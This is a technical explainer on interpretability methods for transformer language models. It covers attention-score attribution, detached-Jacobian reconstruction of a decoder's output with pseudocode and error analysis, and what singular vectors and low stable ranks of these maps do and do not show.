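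For each prompt, they compared a graph for the probe with a graph for the next token. Removing features that appeared only in the token's graph changed the predicted token in 92% to 100% of cases but barely affected the probe's score. In Gemma 2 2B, removing features that appeared only in the toxicity probe's graph reduced that probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing any predicted tokens. The separation was less clear for truthfulness. Removing that probe's features changed 25% of the predicted tokens in Gemma and had no measurable effect on the probe's score in Llama 3.2 1B.

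### Why a head attends where it does

All of these graphs use the recorded attention weights, so they show what information moved between positions but not why a head attended to one position rather than another. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" token. It doesn't show that heads attended to this token because it followed an earlier "Aunt", although researchers had already explained this attention pattern in the small attention-only models.

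The omission is worse in a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say they found many prompts for which missing attention makes the graphs "essentially useless".

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added an explanation of the attention scores. Before the softmax, the score between a query position $q$ and a key position $k$ is

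$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_k,\qquad W_{QK}=W_Q^\top W_K.$$

If each vector is a sum of features $v_m$ with activations $a_m$, multiplying out the product gives one term for every pair of features:

$$a_m^{(q)}\,a_n^{(k)}\;v_m^\top W_{QK}\,v_n.$$

These terms, together with terms for the biases and reconstruction errors, add up exactly to the score. If the features in the two-token example are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the second token has both and the first has only (1, 0). The second token's score with the first is 1, all from the (1, 0) feature they share. Its score with itself is 2 because the (0, 1) feature adds another 1, which is why it attends more to itself than to the first token.

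The explanation also has to include which heads matter for each edge in the graph. The number of routes through heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by using sparse autoencoders at every layer to describe the residual stream as a sum of features. Each edge then connects neighbouring layers, and its attention part is a sum over heads. The drawback is that, unlike with transcoders, effects through the MLPs are not linear.

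In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads appeared to combine a general search for names with a search for the names of aunts and uncles. To test this, the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the keys at "Sally" and left the values unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other names for aunts. Producing this effect required changing between 3% and 10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many when the researchers froze the attention weights of the remaining heads. They suggest that other heads normally compensate when some stop attending, and that freezing prevents this.

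In another example, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features that lead to the answer receive strong inputs from fairly generic features at "banana". These inputs don't make clear why the answers differ, but different heads carry them in each case. The combination of "yellow" and "banana" raises the attention scores of one set of heads and lowers those of another, while "red" and "banana" does the reverse. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

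This method explains attention scores rather than attention weights. Softmax normalizes the scores across positions, so a head may attend to one token because the scores of the others are low. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for every position, but they have no automatic way to find the important negative terms. The number of feature pairs also grows with the square of the number of features. With rotary encoding, the scores also depend partly on positions, which residual stream features don't include.

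The number of pairs may be less of a problem than it seems. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) computed similar coefficients for pairs of query and key features and found them quite sparse. In one example text, a single pair had a much stronger coefficient than any other.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) dealt with softmax directly. They used the singular value decomposition to split a head's query-key matrix into pairs of directions, then measured how much each earlier component wrote along each direction. They removed the most important contributions one by one, recomputing the real attention weight each time, until that weight fell below a threshold. They also applied the rotary rotations to the token vectors, so that one matrix per head gives the correct scores at every position. Repeating the procedure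 for earlier heads produces a graph that traces why the model attended where it did, without a replacement model.

They compared this with an older version of the method that used a linear approximation to softmax. On a task that requires working out which of two people receives something, the average graph for Gemma 2 2B shrank from 7,086 edges to 215. They also had a language model describe what each edge responds to, and tested whether the description fitted the edge's strongest examples better than random text. By this test, 63% of the edges were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. The test is lenient, since a description can pass while missing much of what the edge does.

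Researchers can also start from a feature and find out how a head represents it. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) paired each query with one key that matched it on a chosen feature and another that didn't. They averaged $qk^\top$ separately over the matching and non-matching pairs, then took the difference between the two averages. The singular vectors of this difference give the directions that represent the feature in the queries and keys.

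The first tests used small heads trained to retrieve an item by matching two hidden variables. When a head had enough dimensions, the method recovered the correct number of directions for each variable. Exchanging two keys' coordinates along these directions moved all the attention from one item to the other. When the head had too few dimensions, the variables overlapped and the method couldn't separate them cleanly. The method also found interpretable directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, including some for the category of an item in a list. The remainder of each attention score shows how much the chosen features leave unexplained, but researchers have to decide in advance which features to look for.

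Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, instead changed the models to leave less attention to explain. They trained GPT-2 and OLMo-7B further with a penalty on the number of connections between positions, while keeping the loss close to its original value. GPT-2 then used 0.22% of its possible connections, with a target loss of 3.50 compared with 3.48 before. OLMo used 0.44%, with a target loss of 2.29 compared with 2.25. Fewer heads carried each edge of an attribution graph, so the responsible heads were easier to identify. The resulting explanations apply to the retrained model, whose attention may have different causes from the original's.

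## Computing the whole map and checking the reconstruction

With gates, normalization denominators and attention weights held constant, every remaining step of a decoder is linear. An analyst could multiply the layers' matrices together by hand, but it is easier to use automatic differentiation, the part of a machine-learning library that computes derivatives by applying the chain rule to each step of a program. The derivative of a linear function is the function's own matrix, so if the library treats the frozen factors as constants, the derivative it returns is the frozen map.

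### The algorithm

Golden implements this in the machine-learning library PyTorch, where the stop-gradient instruction is called `detach`. In the pseudocode below, `stop(v)` returns `v` unchanged but has a derivative of zero.

```
# x_1 ... x_k: embeddings of the prompt's tokens, d numbers each

frozen_decoder(x):
    h = x
    for each block:
        u = scale_1 * h / stop(rms(h))
        a = stop(softmax(scores(W_Q u, W_K u)))
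        h = h + W_O (a applied to W_V u)
        u = scale_2 * h / stop(rms(h))
        h = h + W_out (stop(SiLU(W u)) * (Z u))
    return scale_3 * h[last] / stop(rms(h[last]))

y = original_decoder(x)                  # output vector, last position
for j = 1 ... d:
    row j of J_1 ... J_k = gradient of frozen_decoder(x)[j]
                           with respect to x_1 ... x_k
y_hat = J_1 x_1 + ... + J_k x_k
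error = norm(y - y_hat) / norm(y)
```

The frozen decoder computes the same numbers as the original, because `stop` doesn't change any values. Recording the frozen factors doesn't require a separate run, because each `stop` uses the value the current run has just computed. The gated MLP here freezes the whole SiLU branch, as in Golden's equation for Llama.

The output $y$ is the vector just before the unembedding. The unembedding is linear, so the dot product of a token's unembedding vector with each term $J_ix_i$ gives that term's contribution to the token's score.

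A single gradient is enough to compute each token's share of one output score. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) described this shortcut in *XAI for Transformers*, three years before Golden's paper. They detached the attention weights and the LayerNorm denominators, computed the gradient of the score, and multiplied it by the input embeddings to get one number per token. They tested the method by comparing the sum of these numbers with the score in two classifiers, one for film reviews and one for handwritten digits. They did not freeze the activation functions, so in a model with GELU the numbers may not add up exactly to the score. Golden's procedure also freezes the activation gates, and it keeps whole matrices instead of single numbers.

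### Why there is one matrix per token

The decoder's input is a list of $k$ vectors. If we join them into one long vector, the frozen map is a single matrix with $d$ rows and $kd$ columns. Cutting this matrix into $k$ square pieces gives $J_1,\dots,J_k$, each of which multiplies one token's embedding. In a model with rotary position encoding, two occurrences of a word in a prompt have the same embedding but different matrices, because the model uses them differently.

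Each matrix depends on the whole prompt because its frozen factors do. Take the two-token attention head from the previous section, where the tokens were (1, 0) and (1, 1) and the first one got a weight of 0.269. If the second token changes to (1, 0), both scores become 1 and both weights become 0.5. The first token's block then changes from

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0.269\\0.538&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{to}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0&0.5\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

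although the first token itself is the same as before.

Golden illustrates this with Llama 3.2 3B. Given only the marker for the beginning of a text, the model generates "The", then a space, then "201", the first three tokens of "The 2019-2020 season". The marker's matrix differs for each of these three predictions. The model's calculations at the marker's position don't change, because later tokens can't influence them, but each prediction is made at a different final position, which the marker's information reaches through different attention weights and gates.

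### Reconstruction errors

The published version of Golden's paper reports results for the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, up to Qwen 3 14B. Its appendix adds Phi 4 Mini, Ministral 8B, OLMo 2 7B and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model that DeepSeek trained further. The first version also included Llama 3.3 70B with weights compressed to four bits.

The error depends on the precision of the arithmetic, so the natural scale for judging it is machine epsilon, the gap between 1 and the next larger number that the format can represent.

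| Precision | Machine epsilon | Reported reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Half (16 bits) | $9.8\times10^{-4}$ | about $10^{-3}$ |
| Single (32 bits) | $1.2\times10^{-7}$ | about $10^{-6}$ |
| Double (64 bits) | $2.2\times10^{-16}$ | below $10^{-13}$ |

The half- and single-precision figures come from the first version, and the double-precision figure comes from the published one. In double precision, the error was around $10^{-14}$ times the size of the output, and every coordinate of the reconstruction matched the output to within a tolerance of $10^{-13}$.

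The two versions measure the error differently. The first divides the standard deviation of the error by the standard deviation of the output, both taken across coordinates. This misses any error that is the same in every coordinate. If a reconstruction were too high by 1 everywhere, the standard deviation of its error would be zero. The published version divides the length of the error vector by the length of the output vector, so it includes such errors.

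The drop in error from one row of the table to the next is stronger evidence than any single figure, because rounding errors shrink at higher precision while the effect of a missing term stays the same size. If an analyst forgets a bias that accounts for a thousandth of the output, the resulting error in half precision is about as large as ordinary rounding error and easy to overlook. In double precision, it is ten billion times larger than the tolerance.

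Hugging Face's Llama code converts vectors to single precision inside RMSNorm, and this rounding alone limits the agreement to roughly $10^{-7}$. A double-precision test has to remove the conversion to reach $10^{-13}$. Rounding the attention weights doesn't reduce the agreement, because the frozen map uses the same rounded weights as the model.

On the same prompt, "The bridge out of Marin is the", the ordinary Jacobian doesn't reproduce the output, though Golden doesn't give a number for the error. Normalization contributes to this failure, and so does attention, because the ordinary Jacobian includes the change in the attention weights. Ali and colleagues show that for a head whose inputs and scores average zero, the resulting discrepancy is twice the covariance between the attention scores and the vectors that the head combines. The two-token head gives the same result without that assumption.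 Its output is (0.731, 2), but multiplying its ordinary Jacobian by its input gives (1.124, 2). The excess of 0.393 in the first coordinate is twice the covariance of 0.197.

### What the computation costs

In Llama 3.2 3B, each token's matrix has $3{,}072^2$ entries, or about 9.4 million, which take up 38 megabytes in single precision. An eight-token prompt needs about 300 megabytes, and a 400-token prompt needs 15 gigabytes.

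A backward pass, the same operation that computes gradients during training, computes the derivatives of one output coordinate with respect to every number in the input. This gives one row of each of the $k$ matrices. The full map takes 3,072 backward passes, one for each output coordinate, however long the prompt is, but each pass takes more computation as the prompt grows. Software usually runs the passes in batches, which is faster but uses more memory.

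Golden reports that computing the map for an eight-token prompt took about 10 seconds for Llama 3.2 3B in single precision on a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, and 20 seconds for Qwen 3 14B in double precision on a GPU with 40 gigabytes. However, 40 gigabytes is too little to hold the Qwen model in double precision, because 14 billion weights at eight bytes each take up 112 gigabytes. Either the run kept part of the model off the GPU or at lower precision, or the paper misstates the hardware or the precision. It is safer to plan for 112 gigabytes when running a similar computation.

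These requirements are for one predicted token. A hundred-token answer takes a hundred predictions, each with its own set of matrices.

Computing maps to every position of a prompt would take much more computation and memory. With 100 tokens, there are 5,050 pairs of an output position and an input position at or before it, and their matrices would fill 190 gigabytes in single precision for a model of this size. *Chaos in reason* (2026), which studies how language models amplify small differences as they reason, had the same problem with ordinary Jacobians. It recorded the vectors entering each part of a block during a normal run and computed the Jacobians one part at a time. For normalization and the MLP, which treat each position separately, this requires only one matrix per position. The same approach works for detached Jacobians.

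An analyst can check the reconstruction without computing the full Jacobians, because forward-mode differentiation computes the product of a Jacobian and a chosen vector in one pass through the network. If the vector is the prompt's embeddings, the result is $\sum_iJ_ix_i$, the complete reconstruction. Replacing all but one of those embeddings with zeros gives the remaining token's contribution. An analyst can therefore test a new model in seconds and compute the full matrices only if the test succeeds.

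### Longer prompts and the Lanczos method

Analysts often want only the largest singular values of a matrix $J$ and their directions, which can be found without computing the whole matrix. Golden finds them with Lanczos iteration, a standard method that needs only a way to multiply vectors by $J$ and its transpose $J^\top$. Forward-mode differentiation gives $Jv$ for any vector $v$, and a backward pass gives $J^\top u$ for any vector $u$.

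Repeated multiplication by $J^\top J$ turns a vector towards the strongest input direction. The matrix with rows (0, 3) and (1, 0), from the first section, has

$$J^\top J=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&9\end{pmatrix}.$$

Starting from (1, 1), three successive multiplications give (1, 9), (1, 81), and (1, 729). The vector quickly lines up with (0, 1), the direction with singular value 3. Lanczos iteration uses all the vectors produced instead of only the last one, so it needs fewer steps and finds several directions together. It works best when a few singular values are much larger than the rest.

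Golden's implementation for Gemma 3 4B computes the top 16 singular vectors of each token's matrix for prompts of up to 100 tokens. On a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, it handled more than 400 tokens when computing only the top singular vector of each matrix. Gemma 3 4B has embeddings of 2,560 numbers, so 16 singular values and their pairs of vectors take up about one eightieth as much space as the full matrix.

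Keeping only the top singular directions makes the reconstruction inexact, and the size of the error depends on the embedding as well as on the singular values. Suppose a matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 100 and the second by 1. For the input (0.01, 1), the correct output is (1, 1), but keeping only the top direction gives (1, 0). That is an error of 71%, even though the dropped singular value is only 1% of the largest. Anyone who uses the top few directions to explain an output should therefore check how much of that output those directions reproduce on that prompt.

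### Maps for single layers

The same procedure works for any part of the network. Differentiating the residual stream after layer 12 with respect to the embeddings gives a cumulative map from the prompt to that layer. Differentiating the output of layer 12 with respect to its input gives a map for that layer alone. Golden computes both, and separate maps for the attention and MLP outputs before the model adds them to the residual stream.

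For a prompt of one token, the cumulative map is simply the product of the layers' maps. Golden's paper gives that formula and mentions that longer prompts have additional cross-token terms, which it doesn't write out. They arise because attention moves information between positions at every layer. Let $B^{(\ell)}_{ij}$ be the frozen matrix that takes the vector at position $j$ before layer $\ell$ to its contribution at position $i$ after it. With two tokens and two layers, the maps to the last position are

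$$J_1=B^{(2)}_{21}B^{(1)}_{11}+B^{(2)}_{22}B^{(1)}_{21},\qquad J_2=B^{(2)}_{22}B^{(1)}_{22}.$$

Information from the first token can stay at its own position in layer 1 and move in layer 2, or move in layer 1 and stay at the last position in layer 2. The second token has only one route because information can't move backwards.

A numerical example with one number per token shows the terms adding up. Let the first layer have $B_{11}=2$, $B_{21}=0.5$ and $B_{22}=1.5$, and let the second have $B_{21}=0.4$ and $B_{22}=1.2$. Then

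$$J_1=0.4\cdot2+1.2\cdot0.5=1.4,\qquad J_2=1.2\cdot1.5=1.8.$$

For the inputs 1 and 2, the first layer gives 2 and 3.5, and the second gives $0.4\cdot2+1.2\cdot3.5=5$ at the last position. The two maps give the same total, $1.4\cdot1+1.8\cdot2=5$.

The number of terms grows quickly. In Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, information from the first token of an eight-token prompt can reach the last position along about 5.4 million different sequences of positions. Automatic differentiation adds up the terms for all these sequences without listing them, just as multiplying two matrices adds up products without listing routes.

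Stacking the vectors of all positions into one long vector simplifies the bookkeeping. Each layer is then a single large matrix made of the blocks $B_{ij}$, and the whole map is an ordinary product of these matrices. In a later comment, Golden describes the overall transform as the product of each layer's set of detached Jacobians, which is correct if each set includes the blocks between positions. In each layer's matrix, the blocks above the diagonal are zero. *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs* (2026) proves the corresponding fact for ordinary Jacobians, that if each position's output depends only on that position and earlier ones, its derivative with respect to any later position is zero.

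Maps for parts of the network also help locate mistakes. If the cumulative reconstruction is accurate through layer 11 and wrong after layer 12, the mistake is in layer 12. Ali and colleagues used a similar idea to find which components do not preserve the sum. They multiplied the vectors entering and leaving a component by their gradients and found that the totals differed for attention heads and LayerNorm.

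### Features that break exactness

The models Golden tested have no biases in their linear layers and send every token through the same MLPs. Other models need additional steps.

**Biases and learned shifts.** Bias-free layers are now common. For example, the baseline model in *GatedV* (2026) has RMSNorm, rotary positions, SwiGLU and no biases in any learned linear map. GPT-2 and Pythia have biases throughout and a learned shift in every LayerNorm. Qwen 2.5 has biases on its queries, keys and values, but Qwen 3 does not. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have biases in attention and the MLPs, and add 1 to the unfrozen branch of the gated MLP, which acts like another bias.

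The remedy is the extra coordinate that always equals one, or equivalently a separate constant vector $c$ in

$$y=\sum_iJ_ix_i+c.$$

Automatic differentiation doesn't return $c$, but the analyst can compute it by running the decoder on all-zero embeddings with the recorded factors. The recorded factors are needed because, with `stop` alone, the decoder would recompute the factors from the zeros. Setting $c=y-\sum_iJ_ix_i$ instead would make the sum exact even if the code contained mistakes.

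Query and key biases need no treatment because they affect only the attention weights, but value biases do. When a head's attention weights sum to one, its value bias adds the same vector at every position and for every prompt. In the gpt-oss models, each head can also assign attention to a learned "sink" that has no value vector. The weights on real tokens then sum to less than one, and the contribution of the value bias shrinks in proportion.

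**Fused kernels.** This obstacle comes from the software rather than the model. Programs such as FlashAttention compute attention in one combined operation and never store the full table of weights, so the analyst has no weights to detach. One solution is to switch to a plain implementation, which most libraries offer. Another is to detach the queries and keys before calling the fused operation. Gradients can then flow only through the values, and *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) gives the formula for this part of the gradient. If $A$ is the table of weights and $G$ is the gradient arriving at the head's output, the gradient at the values is

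$$A^\top G.$$

A head with frozen weights would give the same result, so both solutions produce the same map. The plain version is still necessary for double precision, which FlashAttention doesn't support, and for forward-mode differentiation, which fused operations often lack. Fused versions of RMSNorm and SwiGLU cause the same problem, so the analyst has to replace them with ordinary code.

**Soft-capping.** Gemma 2 limits its output scores by replacing each score $s$ with $30\tanh(s/30)$, so a score of 30 becomes 22.8. This step comes after the unembedding, so it doesn't affect a reconstruction of the output vector. To reconstruct the capped scores as well, the analyst needs to multiply each original score by a frozen factor equal to the capped score divided by the original, which is 0.762 in this example. Using the derivative, 0.420, would give the wrong answer. Gemma 2 also caps its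 attention scores before the softmax, but freezing the attention weights already accounts for this. Gemma 3 has neither cap.

**Mixture-of-experts routing.** Many of the largest open-weight models replace each MLP with a collection of smaller ones, called experts. A router chooses a few experts for each token and adds up their outputs with weights that depend on the input. Mixtral, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, gpt-oss and two of the Qwen 3 models work this way. The analyst has to hold both the choice of experts and their weights constant. If the router gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to two experts with frozen matrices $M_A$ and $M_B$, the layer's matrix is

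$$0.7\,M_A+0.3\,M_B.$$

It's easy to forget to freeze the weights that combine the experts' outputs. Differentiation automatically treats the choice of experts as fixed, because choosing the highest scores has no useful derivative, but it does differentiate the weights. Suppose two experts output 10 and 0 with weights 0.7 and 0.3, so the correct total is 7. If the weights come from a softmax over two scores that are linear in the input, leaving them unfrozen gives 8.78.

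DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 have another normalization denominator that needs freezing. These models compress the information that attention stores for each token, and they normalize the compressed vector before computing the values from it. The denominator of this normalization lies on the path to the output, unlike those of query and key normalization, which can be ignored in a frozen map.

### What the check proves

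The reconstruction equals the output by algebra, so a small error shows that the analyst froze every nonlinear factor and included every constant. It doesn't show anything about what the model has learned, since a transformer with random weights would give an equally small error.

The test is still worth running because coding mistakes are easy to make. It detects an unfrozen denominator, a forgotten bias or a product with both branches left free, but it can't detect which branch of a gated MLP the analyst froze.

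The comparison should use the unmodified model's output. Inserting the stop-gradients usually requires rewriting parts of the network, and a mistake in the rewrite can change the network's output and the frozen map in the same way. For example, if someone copies the misprinted GELU constant from Golden's appendix, the rewritten network will match its own frozen map to within rounding error, but both will differ from Gemma 3.

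A match with the original is even less informative when the method includes a correction term, such as the error nodes in attribution graphs. *DifFRACT* also adds such a term to its frozen attention layers, so they would match the original even if the frozen attention weights were wrong. Golden's reconstruction has no correction term, so a mistake in freezing produces a mismatch.

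## What the singular vectors and ranks of the maps show

The matrices of a detached Jacobian are too large to read entry by entry, so Golden summarizes each one with its singular value decomposition, which gives short lists of words and a count of the directions the matrix uses. The words are often related to the prompt, and the counts are very low. Both findings may have simpler explanations, which the published experiments don't rule out.

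### From singular vectors to words

The decomposition writes the matrix for token $i$ as

$$J_i^+=\sum_k s_k\,u_k v_k^\top .$$

Each right singular vector $v_k$ is a direction in the space of input embeddings, so Golden labels it with the tokens whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to it. Each left singular vector $u_k$ is a direction in the output space, so Golden multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to score every token and labels it with the highest-scoring ones.

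Llama 3.2 3B's most likely next token after "The bridge out of Marin is the" is "most". The leading left singular vectors correspond to "most" and "first", either of which could continue the sentence. The right singular vectors correspond to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with tokens that have no clear connection to the prompt. The largest rows and columns of the matrices correspond to similar words. The left and right vectors differ substantially, as we would expect of a matrix that turns the words of a prompt into a prediction, whereas in a denoiser they nearly coincide.

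Reversing the signs of both $u_k$ and $v_k$ leaves the matrix unchanged but swaps the highest-scoring tokens with the lowest-scoring ones. The natural choice is the sign that makes $v_k\cdot x_i$ positive, because $u_k$ then points in the direction the token pushes the output.

Golden counts directions using the stable rank, as defined earlier for denoisers. A stable rank of 1.06 means that the squares of the singular values other than the largest add up to 6% of the largest value's square.

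### The Marin prompt, layer by layer

The same procedure works for the map from the prompt to any layer's output. The table below is an excerpt from one of Golden's layer tables. It shows some of the words for the top singular vector, for the first three tokens of the Marin prompt. The model, from the Qwen 3 family, goes on to predict "only".

| Layer | "The" | "bridge" | "out" |
|---|---|---|---|
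| 22 | tweaking, CONSTANTS | vacc, getch, Period | first, hardest, fastest |
| 25 | largest, most, first | bridge, gateway | hardest, ones, exit |
| 28 | bridge, longest, largest | bridge, bridges | highway, exit, bottleneck |
| 33 | only, first, last | bridge, bridges | only, first, last |

The published version of Golden's paper labels this model Qwen 3 14B, but the first version lists the same entries under Qwen 3 8B, so one of the labels must be wrong.

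Other models show a similar progression. In Llama 3.1 8B, which predicts "Golden", the words at layer 14 are mostly fragments of computer code. By layers 17 and 18 they include Oakland, Marin and San, and "Golden" appears at layer 19. Gemma 3 4B also predicts "Golden", but in the last layer listed, the top vector for the first token has "most", "only" and "one" ahead of it. The second vector for that token is unreadable in that layer, with entries such as "azitt" and "qttr". The lists include words about bridges, but also plenty of other material. In the Qwen table, for example, the third vector for "out" gives Saddam, Mosul and Kuwait at layer 28.

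Golden leaves the earliest layers out of the tables because their decoded words are unintelligible, and compares the later appearance of readable words to a phase change. The decoding method may be partly responsible, because it applies the unembedding matrix, which the model uses only after its last layer, to vectors from much earlier layers. An early vector could contain usable information in a form that this matrix doesn't translate into words. Ostrow and colleagues describe tools called lenses that decode a layer's ordinary activations in this way, sometimes after a learned correction. Researchers had already used lenses to show that predictions form gradually across layers. To find out what the singular vectors add, one would have to decode the ordinary activations for the same prompts and compare the two sets of words.

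In Llama 3.2 3B, the top two singular vectors of the first ten layers barely overlap with those of the last layer, and the overlap begins to grow at layer 11. The stable rank of the cumulative map falls steadily with depth, but the stable rank of the maps for individual layers has a large peak near the end of the network. A late layer can therefore use many directions even though the cumulative map from the prompt uses few.

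### A hundred short phrases

Golden also compared Llama 3.2 3B with Qwen 3 4B on 100 short phrases, such as "Will break" and "The old man". The average stable rank for the first token was 1.06 in Llama, where that token is a beginning-of-text marker, and 1.01 in Qwen, where it is the first word of the phrase. At later tokens, Qwen's ranks were higher than Llama's. Golden was surprised that Llama's marker had a lower rank than the first real word.

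Golden then sorted the words from the left singular vectors into four hand-made categories:

- In 21 phrases, the top vectors of both models contained similar common continuations. For "To see", both gave words such as "the", "a" and "what".
- In 14, Llama's secondary vectors seemed more abstract and Qwen's more direct. For "Will break", Llama gave "confidentiality" and "promises", while Qwen gave "ties" and "neck".
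- In 38, Qwen's secondary vectors contained related words in other languages, such as the Chinese for "vase" and "window" after "The broken".
- In 33, one of Qwen's secondary vectors consisted largely of word fragments such as "ing" and "ment".

The counts add up to 106 because some phrases belong to more than one category. The multilingual result is the most convincing, since words for breakable objects are unlikely to follow "broken" by chance. The contrast between abstract and direct words depends much more on judgement. For "The solution", the abstract words from Llama are "vector", "lattice" and "eigen", and the direct ones from Qwen are "set" and "definition". Golden doesn't describe a scoring rule or mention a second rater. The conclusion that the main direction in transformers sets up a grammatical framework is also much broader than a pattern in 21 of 100 phrases.

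### A large singular value may contribute little

Golden concludes from the low ranks that a few singular vectors can approximate the entire forward computation. Whether they can depends on the input as well as the matrix. The contribution of one singular direction to the output is

$$s_k\,(v_k\cdot x_i)\,u_k ,$$

so a large $s_k$ has little effect if the embedding has almost no component along $v_k$.

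The earlier example matrix, which multiplies one coordinate by 100 and the other by 1, has a stable rank of only 1.0001. But for the input (0.01, 1), both directions contribute equally to the output.

Golden's papers don't report how much of each output the top few singular directions reproduce, and a low stable rank isn't enough to show that they reproduce most of it. If embeddings pointed in random directions, the expected squared length of each direction's contribution would be proportional to $s_k^2$. The top direction's average share of the total would then be one divided by the stable rank, or 94% for a stable rank of 1.06. But a model learns its embeddings and its other weights together, so there's no reason to assume that they are randomly aligned.

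Ostrow and colleagues prove a related result, that the singular values of an averaged Jacobian don't determine how much of the variation in a model's activations its directions explain. The directions can explain almost all of the variation or almost none.

The words for a left vector also need weighting. If $w_q$ is the unembedding vector of token $q$, then direction $k$ adds

$$s_k\,(v_k\cdot x_i)\,(u_k\cdot w_q)$$

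to that token's score. Ranking directions by this number would show which of them support a particular prediction. Ranking them by $s_k$ shows only which ones the matrix would amplify most if the input contained them.

### Low rank from multiplying many matrices

Long products of matrices tend to have one dominant direction, even if the matrices are random. Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026), in *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate*, prove this for networks whose gates are fixed in advance. These networks' matrices have the same form as those of the bias-free ReLU networks described earlier. The theorem assumes untrained networks with random weights and gates randomly set to 0 or 1. The $k$th singular value then changes with the number of layers $L$ roughly as $e^{\gamma_kL}$, and each rate $\gamma_k$ is smaller than the one before. The ratio of the second singular value to the first therefore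 shrinks towards zero as layers are added. If the first two rates differ by 0.1, the second singular value is about 6% of the first after 28 layers.

Unlike these networks, transformers have residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. *Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks* (2020) extends the result to random products with such connections and finds that they don't prevent the collapse in very deep networks unless the layers' own contributions shrink as the network gets deeper. The theory describes the limit of great depth, so we can't use it to work out how far the collapse goes in a real model with a few dozen layers.

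Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, measured rank using ordinary Jacobians. They computed one per layer, multiplied them together, and compared models before and after training. Their measure, the effective rank, uses the entropy of the squared singular values and gives more weight to small ones than the stable rank does. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1 has a stable rank of 2 and an effective rank of 20, so their numbers can't be compared directly with Golden's.

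| Model | Effective rank of the last layer alone | Effective rank of all layers multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | about 4,006 | about 326 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | not given here | about 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | about 436 | 6.7 |

Multiplication lowers the rank in the untrained model, but training lowers it about eight times further. The true effect of training may be larger, because Fernando and Guitchounts kept only the top 512 singular values while multiplying. This caps the effective rank of the product at 512, which affects the untrained model but hardly affects the trained ones.

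They also altered the layers' matrices, keeping the eigenvalues but removing the part that prevents the eigenvectors from being perpendicular. This raised the effective rank of Llama's product from 7.1 to 45.4 but made almost no difference in the untrained OLMo. The low rank of a trained model therefore depends on structure its layers have learned, not only on the number of layers.

Training also mattered in a separate experiment. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) arranged a model's output scores for many combinations of prompts and continuations in one large matrix. The matrix was close to low rank for trained models but not for an untrained OLMo model with a billion parameters.

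Neither experiment used frozen maps. Fernando and Guitchounts also passed each token's vector through each layer without the other tokens, so their matrices leave out the movement of information between positions. The evidence makes it unlikely that depth alone accounts for Golden's ranks, but confirming this would require computing detached Jacobians for an untrained model. Depth also can't explain why the first token has the lowest rank, because every token's map covers the same number of layers.

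### Massive activations on the first token

Massive activations, the coordinates that dominate some normalization denominators, can be hundreds or thousands of times the normal size. They usually appear on the first token of a prompt. In Llama 2 7B, they first appear in the output of layer 2. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that attention in later layers concentrates on the tokens that have them.

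Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, placed every token in the vocabulary at the start of a prompt. In each of the seven models tested, more than 98% of tokens developed massive activations there, including 99.77% in Llama 3 8B and 99.93% in Qwen 3 8B. The same tokens rarely did so at later positions. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention layers apply the same linear map to it in every prompt. That map turns the token's vector towards a trigger direction, which an early MLP amplifies enormously. In Qwen 3 8B, the amplification happens in the seventh of 36 layers, and the last two layers cancel it.

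This mechanism would produce a frozen map of very low rank. A frozen MLP is a sum of terms $g_k\,d_ku_k^\top$, one for each hidden unit, where $u_k$ is now the direction the unit reads and $d_k$ the direction it writes. If a few units with nearly parallel directions dominate the sum, the result is close to a single term $S\,d\,u^\top$. Adding the residual connection gives

$$I+S\,d\,u^\top .$$

With 3,072 coordinates, the identity has a stable rank of 3,072. If $S=1{,}000$ and $d$ and $u$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, the stable rank of the whole matrix is about 1.003. The next normalization divides everything by one large number, which leaves the stable rank unchanged. After that, the last position receives input from the first token only through this one direction, except for what attention moved in earlier layers.

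The explanation also fits the result that surprised Golden, since Llama's marker is the first token. Golden attributes the marker's large singular values to positional information being mixed with meaning. With rotary encoding, however, position affects a frozen map only through the attention weights. These weights scale a head's matrix, which doesn't change its stable rank.

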